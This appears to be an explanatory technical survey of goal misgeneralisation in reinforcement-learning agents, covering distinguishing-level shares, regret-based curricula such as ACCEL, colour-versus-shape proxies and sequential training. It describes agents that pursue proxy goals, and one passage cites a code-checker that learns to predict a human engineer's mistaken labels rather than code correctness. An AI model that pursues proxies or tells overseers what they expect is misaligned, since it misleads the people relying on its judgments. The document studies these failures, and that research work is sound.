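In these experiments, each policy update used 256 levels, with 128 steps in each, so a run of 200 million steps included about 1.56 million levels. The table shows what different shares of distinguishing levels mean for a run of that length. The second column is for a policy that earns 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in distinguishing ones.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Average return of the proxy policy | Distinguishing levels in the run | Batches with at least one |
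|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.001% | 0.99999 | 16 | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 156 | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 1,560 | 23% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 15,600 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 156,000 | over 99.9% |

If 0.1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, the chance that a batch of 256 levels contains at least one of them is $1 - 0.999^{256}$, or about 23%. More than three quarters of the updates therefore provide no training signal that favours the intended goal over the proxy. When a batch does contain a distinguishing level, it usually contains only one.

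Training on a thousand times more levels would not change the second column. If the share is zero, it would not change the third column either, because a thousand times zero is still zero. This is why CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 varied levels still ran past the coin.

The agents that failed when distinguishing levels were a small share of training had often still trained on many of them. In Cheese in the Corner, an agent trained with domain randomisation saw about 15,600 distinguishing levels at a share of 1%, but did not learn the intended goal. Ordinary levels were 99 times as common, and a policy that went to the corner did perfectly in all of those.

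When the share is above zero, longer training can help by reducing the slack. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish by continuing training with randomisation for up to 1,500 million steps. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. Extra training helped less as the share shrank further. Even after 1,500 million steps, randomisation did worse at these shares than most of the regret-based methods did within 200 million.

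This agrees with the theorem only roughly, because nobody knows the value of $\varepsilon$ for a given training run. It also shows that the 1% threshold in that environment is not fixed. A designer with enough computing power to train for several times as long could use a somewhat smaller share of levels that separate the goal from the proxy.

### Why 2% was enough in CoinRun but 1% was not in a maze

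The limit derived above suggests comparing how much reward an agent loses by following the proxy in each case. *CoinRun* tested a simple policy that only moves and jumps to the right, and it collected randomly placed coins in 55.5% of levels. An agent trained with the coin always at the end collected them in 59.1%. That agent therefore lost at most about 41% of the reward in a distinguishing level by ignoring the coin. When such levels make up 2% of training, the loss is at most 0.8% of the average return.

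In Cheese on a Dish, a mouse that goes to the dish instead of the cheese usually gets no reward, so if 1% of training levels separate the two, the average return falls by about 1%. Randomisation corrected the agent in both cases, although the loss was small. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that always stays in the corner also loses up to 1% of the average return when 1% of levels separate the goal from the proxy, but randomisation failed there, so the size of the loss cannot fully explain when randomisation works.

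The environments also differ in how much an agent has to learn from the distinguishing levels. A CoinRun agent can already run and jump, and the coin is often close to its route. The agent also touches many coins by accident, so it regularly receives a reward. In Cheese on a Dish, the ordinary levels already teach the mouse to walk to an object anywhere in the maze, so it only has to learn which of the two objects to walk to.

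In Cheese in the Corner, the ordinary levels teach the mouse to reach only one square. The rare distinguishing levels have to teach it to reach all the others and also reward it for going there. This would explain why the mouse needs a larger share of distinguishing levels, but the experiments did not test this directly.

Keys and Chests may need a large share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy for a different reason, which is that pursuing the proxy usually loses the agent little reward. As in the earlier version of the game, a detour to collect surplus keys barely reduces the value of later chests. The agent loses much reward only if it runs out of time before it has opened every chest it could have opened.

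The agent's observations matter too. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. One grid marks the cheese, but six identical grids mark the dish, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted to make the dish easier to learn from. When they used only one grid for the dish, randomisation was somewhat robust even if only a small share of levels distinguished the cheese from the dish. Adding copies made randomisation much more likely to produce a dish-seeking agent. The copies did not change the reward or the share of distinguishing levels, so neither can explain the difference.

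They also tried moving the cheese only within a small square around the corner, which resembles the earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Randomisation gave poor results for every size of square. The share of levels that separated the goal from the proxy was too small for randomisation to work however far the cheese moved, so this experiment cannot show how much a designer loses by moving it only a short way.

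Some of the difference between the CoinRun and maze results may come from the training set-up. The CoinRun agents trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 100,000 levels, with a learning rate ten times higher than the maze agents'. The thresholds are also imprecise. The smallest nonzero share tested in the CoinRun experiment was 2%, and 10% is only an approximate point on a scale spanning several orders of magnitude. Neither number is a safe minimum for another environment.

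### Finding out a goal and teaching one

A similar ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer watches an agent act and tries to infer which rewards would make its behaviour optimal. Many different rewards usually fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a harmless form of this problem from a serious one.

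The harmless form, representational unidentifiability, mostly concerns the units of reward. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for reaching four different states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can distinguish them, but this doesn't matter because they express the same preferences. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits any behaviour, so no observation can rule it out.

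Experimental unidentifiability is more serious. It arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but the behaviour observed so far is optimal under both. An observer who has only seen a mouse in mazes with cheese in the corner cannot tell whether it wants the cheese or the corner. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another can remove this ambiguity with a small number of environments. If the observer can only choose from a fixed set of environments, some ambiguity may remain.

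Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation can have the same cause, when an agent meets the situations that separate two goals only after training. But training differs from inference. If a mouse always behaves optimally, an observer who sees it walk past reachable cheese to an empty corner can immediately rule out cheese as its goal. In reinforcement learning, one contradiction does not rule out a goal, because the policy changes according to how much reward is at stake and how often.

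A few well-chosen levels can therefore reveal that a trained agent is pursuing the corner, but the agent may still pursue it even if thousands of such levels are mixed into its training. Testing for a suspected proxy takes much less effort than training it away by randomisation.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider what happens when training is perfect but never separates the goals. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every distribution used in training. Suppose an environment is ambiguous in this way, and that in some new situation every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly at the first. Their lemma states that if a training method can produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce one that pursues the second goal in new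 situations.

This corresponds to a share of zero and a slack of zero. The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers that case too, but also applies when training includes some distinguishing levels and stops short of the optimum. Friedl and colleagues define training as ambiguous when the two goals have identical optimal policies in it, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues only require that pursuing the proxy perfectly also serves the intended goal.

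An example from Friedl and colleagues shows that a designer cannot always add distinguishing levels. An agent learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Every label in training is right, so predicting whether the code works and predicting what the engineer will say earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers only on code with mistakes too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the designer added such code to the training set, the engineer would mislabel it, and the agent would earn more reward by pursuing the proxy.

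Abdel Sadek and colleagues rule out this difficulty by assuming that the reward is reliable in levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and that the designer can train the agent in those levels. The lemma by Friedl and colleagues rests on the assumption that the training method does not favour any agent over others that do equally well in training, so it does not apply to a method that reliably favours the intended goal over other goals that fit the training levels.

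## Which of the goals that fit the training does the agent adopt?

Real training methods favour some goals over others. Inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to settle on one solution when several fit the data. It depends on the network's design, the format of the observations and the order of training. The random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the draw of levels, can also affect which goal the agent adopts.

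Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier to learn because it relies on a simpler feature or gives more frequent feedback. They suggest that more frequent feedback is one reason the agent in Keys and Chests learned to collect keys.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, gives a geometric reason to expect simple goals. If a network had only three weights, a simple goal that fixed one weight would leave a plane of suitable networks, while a goal that fixed two would leave only a line, so training should be more likely to land on the plane. The post includes no experiments, and one commenter suspects that the order in which a network learns things matters more.

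### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent would follow a goal's colour or its shape. They trained the agent in mazes where the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so it could recognise the goal by either feature. They then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

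The agent may often have gone to the gem because it could not see the line, rather than because it preferred the gem's colour. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that, in a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time.

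The follow-up therefore used a 5 × 5 maze in which both objects were visible. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train over 1,000 agents. The first hundred learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed. Most of them preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the same agents chose between the yellow gem and a green line, many went to the line.

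The likely explanation is the way agents receive colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow mixes red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either channel. The table shows what each channel contains when the background is black.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
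| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see the red line, so it goes to the gem. When the line is green, the agent can see both, and the paper's hypothesis is that it then chooses the line. An agent that relies on the red channel should ignore the green line and go to the gem.

To check this, the researchers trained another hundred agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. This choice should show which colour channel each agent relied on. Differences in this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often the agents chose the yellow gem over the red line.

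The background also influenced which feature the agents learned, even though the game's usual textures varied from level to level. With those textures, far more agents chose the green line over the gem than chose the red line over it. With black backgrounds, the difference was much smaller. The textures' colours were unevenly spread over the three channels, which may have made the line easier to find in one channel than in another.

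Channels do not explain all of the agents' choices. The researchers trained another hundred agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, but the agents split about evenly, and the researchers did not explain why.

The random seed can also produce rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, a designer who trains five agents with different seeds has about a 1% chance of seeing one.

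### More channels for the dish

The Cheese on a Dish environment is Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the yellow-line maze. Its channels are grids that mark where things are. If the cheese and the dish have one channel each and always appear together, they are interchangeable, so only the random seed can lead the agent to favour one over the other.

The main experiments broke this tie by including six copies of the dish's channel, which made plain randomisation much more likely to produce a dish-seeking agent. To see why copies might have this effect, consider a simplified network that multiplies each channel by a weight and adds up the results. Each time the mouse reaches the cheese and the dish together, training raises the weight of every channel that marks either object by 0.01. Because the cheese has one channel and the dish has six, the cheese's influence grows by 0.01 and the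 dish's by 0.06. By the time the mouse reliably finds its target, most of its behaviour depends on the dish, and there is little pressure left to learn about the cheese.

By the same reasoning, extra channels for the cheese should make the intended goal easier to learn, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this. The extra channels would help only a designer who already knew which object the agent should pursue and could mark it in the observations.

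### An actor and a critic with different proxies

Two components of the same agent can learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which trains a policy (the actor) and a value network that predicts the return (the critic). During training, the method reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. After training, only the actor controls the agent.

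They first tested the critic of their CoinRun agent on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the character pass through the wall at the end. The critic's prediction was highest when the character was touching the wall, just before it went through, but the actor kept running right and went through every time it reached the wall (n = 114).

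The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. This may be because they had different tasks. The critic had to predict the return, and in training, the sight of the wall meant that the reward was close. To choose a button, the actor needed to learn little more than that moving right usually led to the reward.

Later work supports the idea that the two tasks call for different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the actor and the critic separate networks and measured the information in each. On Procgen games, the actor's network held 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network did, and the critic's held 35% more. The critic's network also held much more information about how one moment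 leads to the next. They did not measure goals, so the results do not show that separate networks learn different proxies.

The CoinRun result means that designers cannot rely on the critic to predict what the agent will do. Someone who looked only at the critic's predictions would have expected the character to stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues also point out that an actor could learn the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the right things.

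### Training on one goal after another

Many AI systems go through several stages of training with different objectives. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how earlier stages affect the goals an agent ends up with. The agents moved through random 8 × 8 mazes towards an object with a fixed colour and shape. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) gave 12 possible goals.

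They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black goals. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

The test mazes contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first, if any. They added one new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on each pair. Training had not rewarded a consistent choice between such objects.

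The choices were still consistent. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, like those used to rate chess players, so that a higher score means the agent is more likely to choose that object. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the rest. This figure leaves out near-ties and covers almost 300 agents, because it includes others that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

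The scores revealed several patterns in the 108 agents:

- Shape usually influenced an agent's choices more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses. But one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things, so the rule has exceptions.
- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.
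- A feature shared by both goals became stronger and held back the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

The last pattern makes sense if an agent learns mainly from its failures. An agent that already pursues red things will find the red cross without learning anything about its shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

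### Predicting preferences from the training history

An Elo score describes an agent that somebody has already tested. Brown and Young also wanted to predict preferences from the training history alone, and developed a method called latent policy gradients. It represents each agent by ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, instead of the 4.8 million weights in its network. These numbers determine a value $v$ for every object, and the probability that the agent goes to object $a$ when object $b$ is also present is

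$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object. The method then simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers, step by step, to make the agent more likely to reach each stage's goal. A penalty on certainty stops the value of the goal from growing for ever. With the fitted settings, it levels off at about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching a lone goal 81% of the time.

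Features differ in how fast they gain value. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for a cross, 6.1 for a plus or a ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black, which is also the colour of the walls. In a simplified version, where features do not affect each other and all values start at zero, each stage works like this:

1. Add the current values of the goal's colour and shape.
2. Subtract the total from 1.43 to find the shortfall.
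3. Divide the shortfall between the colour and the shape in proportion to their strengths.

The shortfall for a red cross starts at the full 1.43. Red gets 4.5/13.4 of it, or 0.48, and the cross shape gets the remaining 0.95. The next table applies the same arithmetic to other training histories.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
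| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

This calculation reproduces the main patterns. The diamond keeps its value after the goal changes, red gains from appearing twice, and the cross is worth less than half as much when it comes second. The calculation also implies that an agent trained last on the red cross would still slightly prefer a red diamond (1.64 to 1.43).

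In the full model, training on one feature can raise or lower the value of others. Brown and Young compared it with simpler versions by measuring how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, where zero would be a perfect match.

| Prediction method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Treat all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |
| Use only the last training goal | 0.204 |
| Use all goals but ignore their order | 0.153 |
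| Full model | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

Ignoring the first stage made the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made them hardly any worse. Order affects an agent's values mainly when its two goals share a feature, and Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet fully capture this effect.

The model also worked on training histories it had not been fitted to, with an error of 0.153, almost the same as on the full data. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on two-stage agents was 0.185, about half the error from treating all outcomes as equally likely.

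### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

The yellow-line agent seemed to follow colour, while most of Brown and Young's agents followed shape. One difference between the experiments is how well the agents could see shapes. In the largest of the original mazes, a visible line or gem covered only one to four pixels. Brown and Young drew each square of their maze with 16 × 16 pixels, enough for a recognisable cross or ring.

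The choice of colours also matters. Yellow occupies two channels, so an agent that relied on one channel might see a yellow gem but not a red line. Red, blue and green each use one channel, so Brown and Young's agents did not face the same ambiguity. The results from the 5 × 5 maze may even agree with theirs, because agents that could see both the green line and the yellow gem seem to have preferred the line.

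The original test also compared just one pair of objects. If Brown and Young had trained only on red diamonds, they too might have concluded that colour matters more than shape. The studies used different networks and lengths of training, and neither varied all these factors one at a time. They therefore don't show that agents in general prefer either colour or shape.

### How far a designer can predict the goal

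A designer with data from many similar agents can make useful predictions. Brown and Young's model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that were not near-ties. When they counted only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects, the figure was 79.0%. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its error on new training histories was small, which suggests that it would do nearly as well on those.

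Such data are easy to collect for small mazes but not for large systems, which a designer may be able to train only once. The model also needs a list of the relevant features, so it could not have predicted that agents would rely on a single colour channel unless someone had thought to list channels.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so they could not separate the effect of the history from that of the random seed. Their averages over many agents are more reliable than a prediction about any one agent. A designer can use the known biases to decide which proxies to suspect, but would still have to test each agent in levels where the possible goals lead to different behaviour.

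### What randomising a salient feature would change

A designer who knows which feature an agent is likely to adopt also knows what to vary. If the agent should pursue red things but the goal object in training is always a red cross, the agent will probably learn to pursue crosses. Giving the red object a new shape in every level would make shape useless for recognising the goal.

Varying the feature may not be enough if the maze contains only one object, because "go to any object" still earns the full reward. Brown and Young found a hint of this problem in their two-stage agents, which pursued more kinds of object when their goals had included a greater variety of features. In the yellow-line maze, varying the line's colour might produce an agent with no preference between lines and gems.

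The remedy is to add a second object that has the salient feature but earns no reward. Suppose the intended goal is a red cross and the other object is a blue cross. Let $p_g$, $p_d$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities that the agent reaches the goal, the other object or neither. In Brown and Young's model, leaving aside the strengths and interactions of the features, training changes their values in these proportions:

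$$\text{red: } p_d + p_0, \qquad \text{blue: } -p_d, \qquad \text{cross: } (p_d + p_0) - p_d = p_0.$$

If the agent reaches the red cross 40% of the time, the blue cross 40% and neither 20%, red gains three times as much value as the cross shape, and blue loses value. Once the agent always reaches one of the two objects, the cross shape stops gaining value, but red keeps gaining it as long as the agent sometimes chooses the blue cross. The second object has to appear often enough for these corrections to matter, and its colour and shape should vary, or the agent could learn to avoid blue crosses.

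## Can training on high-regret levels correct the goal?

Adding a second object to a maze helps only if the designer already suspects which feature the agent will follow. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using a teacher that selects training levels by regret, which doesn't require this knowledge. An agent that pursues a proxy goal loses reward in levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, so its regret there is high. The teacher should therefore find these levels and repeat them until the agent's behaviour changes.

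Suppose a mouse always runs to the top left corner, and one training maze in 1,000 has its cheese somewhere else. The mouse has a regret of about 1 in that maze and none in the other 999, so its average regret under plain randomisation is only 0.001. If a teacher chooses these distinguishing mazes half the time, the average rises to 0.5, which creates a strong training signal to change the policy. Once the mouse reaches the cheese in these mazes, its regret there falls, and the teacher moves on to mazes where the mouse still misses the cheese.

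### A guarantee that does not depend on the share

The second theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns any policy $\pi$ whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible. As in their first theorem, the policy can observe the whole level. Write $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the average return when levels come from the distribution $\Lambda$. Then for every distribution over the levels available to the teacher,

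$$V(\pi;\Lambda) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon.$$

The proof has four steps:

1. Take an optimal policy for each level. Because the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can combine them all. This combined policy has zero regret everywhere, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero.
2. The trained policy is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum, so its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level.
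3. Its average regret under $\Lambda$ is therefore also at most $\varepsilon$.
4. The combined policy has the highest possible average return under $\Lambda$. The trained policy's average regret is exactly how far it falls short of that return, so it falls short by at most $\varepsilon$.

The result does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training. Under the first theorem, a policy within 0.01 of the best average return could lose all available reward in deployment if distinguishing levels made up 1% of training or less. A policy within 0.01 of the smallest maximum regret can lose at most 0.01 in any level. However, that is a much stricter requirement, and the theorem gives no method for meeting it. The theorem also limits lost reward without identifying the agent's goal, so an agent could still make detours to pursue a proxy if they reduce its return by no more than $\varepsilon$.

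Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return under every possible level distribution must have a largest regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Any training method that protects against every shift in the level distribution must therefore find a policy whose largest regret is close to the minimum, whether or not the method uses regret.

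Real teachers do not always find the level with the highest regret. If the level a teacher chooses can have regret up to $\eta$ below the maximum, the possible loss grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \eta$. A teacher that misses all the distinguishing levels may have an $\eta$ close to 1, which leaves no useful guarantee.

### When the agent cannot see the whole level

The first step of the proof fails if two levels look the same but require different actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes where the agent cannot see which side the goal is on. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. The agent can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 in both mazes.

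Now suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure earns 0. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, so the teacher keeps choosing the T-mazes, although the agent has nothing left to learn in them. The agent may never learn to solve the ordinary mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for this by adding a term $g(\Lambda)$ to the bound on the loss, which becomes $\varepsilon + g(\Lambda)$. This term is the smallest maximum regret that any policy with the same limited view can achieve, minus the smallest average regret that any such policy can achieve under $\Lambda$. If deployment contains only ordinary mazes, $g(\Lambda)$ is $1 - 0 = 1$. The bound then allows a loss of 1 in mazes worth only 0.9, so it rules out nothing. An agent that pursued a proxy in every ordinary maze would still satisfy the minimax-regret objective.

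Beukman and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, even when regret is computed exactly. In one game, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. Some levels showed the answer and others hid it, and the rewards were ten times larger when it was hidden. The agent trained with level replay practised almost entirely on the hidden-answer levels, and it failed even when it could see the answer.

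Their remedy, ReMiDi, works in rounds:

1. Train on the levels with the highest regret for a fixed number of steps.
2. Stop changing the agent's behaviour in situations that those levels can produce.
3. Look for high regret among levels that the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones, and train there.
4. Repeat.

ReMiDi's agent always pulled the right lever when it could see the answer, and still guessed when it could not. ReMiDi requires knowing which observations the earlier levels can produce, which is impractical in complex environments. Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to contain unavoidable regret, and acknowledge that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They measured success at the task and did not test whether ReMiDi corrects a wrong goal.

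### Two teachers against plain randomisation

In the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the agents could see the whole maze, so hidden information was not an issue. In the three gridworlds described earlier, they compared plain randomisation with two teachers, robust level replay and ACCEL. They ran each teacher with two measures of regret:

- Sampled regret is the highest return any episode has ever reached in the level, minus the current policy's average return there.
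- Exact regret replaces that record with the true maximum, which a program calculates. In the cheese mazes it finds the shortest path, and in Keys and Chests it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting things.

ACCEL made 12 small edits to a level at a time. In the main experiments, these edits could make changes such as moving walls or the mouse, but they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL therefore had to draw a distinguishing level at random before it could make varied copies of it.

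All methods used the same number of simulator steps to update the policy. The teachers used extra steps to score levels, so a run in the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for randomisation.

In both cheese environments, the teachers gave the agent distinguishing levels more often than those levels occurred in the training distribution. In Keys and Chests, they did so only with exact regret. A few rare levels can make up much of the training partly because the selection rule, with the settings used here, gives the highest-scoring level 1,024 times the score-based weight of the second-highest. But the teachers gave the agent fewer distinguishing levels as these became rarer.

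In Cheese in the Corner, both teachers, with either measure of regret, produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing. Domain randomisation needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. The other combinations of teacher and regret measure failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, and level replay with sampled regret was generally the weakest.

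If one in 100,000 levels is a distinguishing level, ACCEL draws only about 16 of them in a run of 200 million training steps. Randomisation trains on about as many, but uses each only once. Level replay draws about 31 because it spends more of its time scoring new levels. It can replay these distinguishing levels but not vary them, whereas ACCEL can turn each one into many different mazes, which probably explains much of ACCEL's advantage.

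The teachers were also less affected by observations that favoured the proxy. Adding copies of the dish's channel to the observations hardly changed their agents' performance or the share of distinguishing levels that the teachers played.

In one test, the cheese was always inside a small square around the corner during training. Domain randomisation had done poorly in this test, but some agents trained by the teachers still learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze.

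Even successful training on high-regret levels left blind spots. In 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the cheese's position, some agents still missed the cheese in particular places. Agents had fewer blind spots when trained with more advanced methods or larger shares of distinguishing levels, although these results show only one training run per setting. An average score can hide a blind spot, because an agent that fails in three of the 122 positions loses only about 2.5% of the average return. That agent will still fail every time if the cheese is always in one of those positions in deployment.

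### Why sampled regret failed in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with sampled regret did worse than plain randomisation. The distinguishing levels there have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent rarely opens all the chests by chance. Sampled regret underestimates the achievable return when no high return has been recorded.

Suppose an agent spends most of such a level collecting keys and opens exactly one chest every time. Ignoring discounting, its highest recorded return and its current average are both 1, so its sampled regret is 0. Its true regret is 2, because it could have opened all three chests. In an ordinary level with three keys and ten chests, the same agent might open between one and three chests, with an average of two. Its sampled regret would then be $3 - 2 = 1$. A teacher using sampled regret would choose the ordinary level, while one using exact regret would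 choose the distinguishing level.

ACCEL makes this error worse by copying levels it has wrongly favoured. It performed worse here than level replay, although its edits gave it an advantage when regret was exact.

Sampled regret works better in the cheese mazes because one lucky episode is enough to give a maze a high score. If a mouse heading for the corner happens to run into the cheese, that return stays on record. The mouse's usual return in that maze remains close to zero, so the score stays high until the mouse learns to find the cheese reliably.

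Newer scores might detect a wrong goal in other ways. When a mouse reaches an empty corner, it gets less reward than its value network probably predicted. The score by Mead and colleagues counts this shortfall, which positive value loss ignores. But their score, like the learnability score $p(1-p)$, would miss a maze where the mouse never reaches the cheese. Yuan and colleagues measure how far a trial update moves the network's weights, and this measure might reflect the shortfall even if the mouse never succeeds. These are predictions from the formulas, because the experiments with these scores measured competence rather than goals.

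Another option is to train a new policy for each level and use its return as the maximum. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FARR, which does this, as requiring a lot of computation when each policy needs long training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the maximum return with a separate policy, as PAIRED does with its second student. This could fail if both students learned the same proxy. If both went to the empty corner, neither would earn any reward, and the estimated regret would be zero.

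### Edits can supply the missing levels

When training starts with no distinguishing levels, level replay has none to store, and ACCEL's edits in the main experiments could not create any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues so tested three more kinds of edit. The table shows how each kind affects a cheese maze when distinguishing levels make up 0.1% of the training distribution.

| Kind of edit | Distinguishing level stays distinguishing | Ordinary level becomes distinguishing |
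|---|---|---|
| Never changes the type of level | 100% | 0% |
| Always redraws the type at the training share | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Redraws it in about 65% of cases | About 35% | About 0.06% |
| Moves the cheese to a random place | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The second kind usually turns a copy of a distinguishing level back into an ordinary one, so ACCEL cannot accumulate distinguishing levels. As this suggests, the second kind was less robust than the first, and the third fell between them.

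Only the fourth kind of edit can produce distinguishing levels when the training share is zero. Even then, ACCEL with these edits filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralisation. In Keys and Chests, the equivalent edit randomly makes either keys or chests scarce, with equal probability. ACCEL found distinguishing levels there too with either measure of regret, perhaps because the edits supplied so many that its poor regret estimates mattered less.

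The designer does not have to know that the mouse will favour the corner, but the edits must be able to move the cheese, because changing only the walls would never reveal the problem. If the program can place the cheese anywhere, the designer could also randomise its position from the start, which works in these mazes without a teacher. The teacher is more useful when the program can change hundreds of things and only a few rare combinations distinguish the goals.

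### Why training for the worst-case return fails

A simpler approach would be to train on the levels where the agent earns least, since an agent with the wrong goal earns little in distinguishing levels. This aims for the policy with the highest worst-case return:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\theta} V(\pi;\theta).$$

No policy can earn anything in a maze where walls cut off the cheese. If even one such maze is available, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so by this measure a mouse that always runs to the corner is as good as one that always finds reachable cheese.

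Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by changing the teachers' score from regret to low return. For most training distributions in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable. In the training distribution, about 18% of ordinary levels and 7% of those meant to be distinguishing were unsolvable. The share is higher for ordinary levels because walls can easily cut off a corner. As distinguishing levels became more common in training, the unsolvable share of the buffer fell to about 50%.

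The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels, so they had not learned the basic skills. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this was mainly because the teacher chose levels where the agent never earned reward, and so had nothing to learn from. Solvable levels that were too hard for the agent would cause the same problem.

### Can training reach the right levels, and is the reward right there?

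Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume access to distinguishing levels and a reliable reward in those levels. The table applies these two assumptions to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Can training include distinguishing levels? | Is the reward right there? |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun with the coin moved | Yes, if the generator can move the coin | Yes, the agent earns it only by collecting the coin |
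| MEDAL-ADR with a misleading partner | Yes, if the designer adds such partners | Yes, it depends on the spheres, not the partner |
| Code checker trained on human labels | Yes, by adding subtly faulty code | No, the engineer mislabels it |

If training cannot include distinguishing levels, the theorem holds only for deployment on the levels that training can include. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly has zero regret on all of those levels, so even an ideal teacher would have nothing to correct. The lemma by Friedl and colleagues covers an extreme version of this case.

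The theorem also assumes that the teacher can search all the available levels. In practice, a distinguishing level may exist but be too rare to find. If one level in a billion is distinguishing, a run that draws three million levels has about a 0.3% chance of including one.

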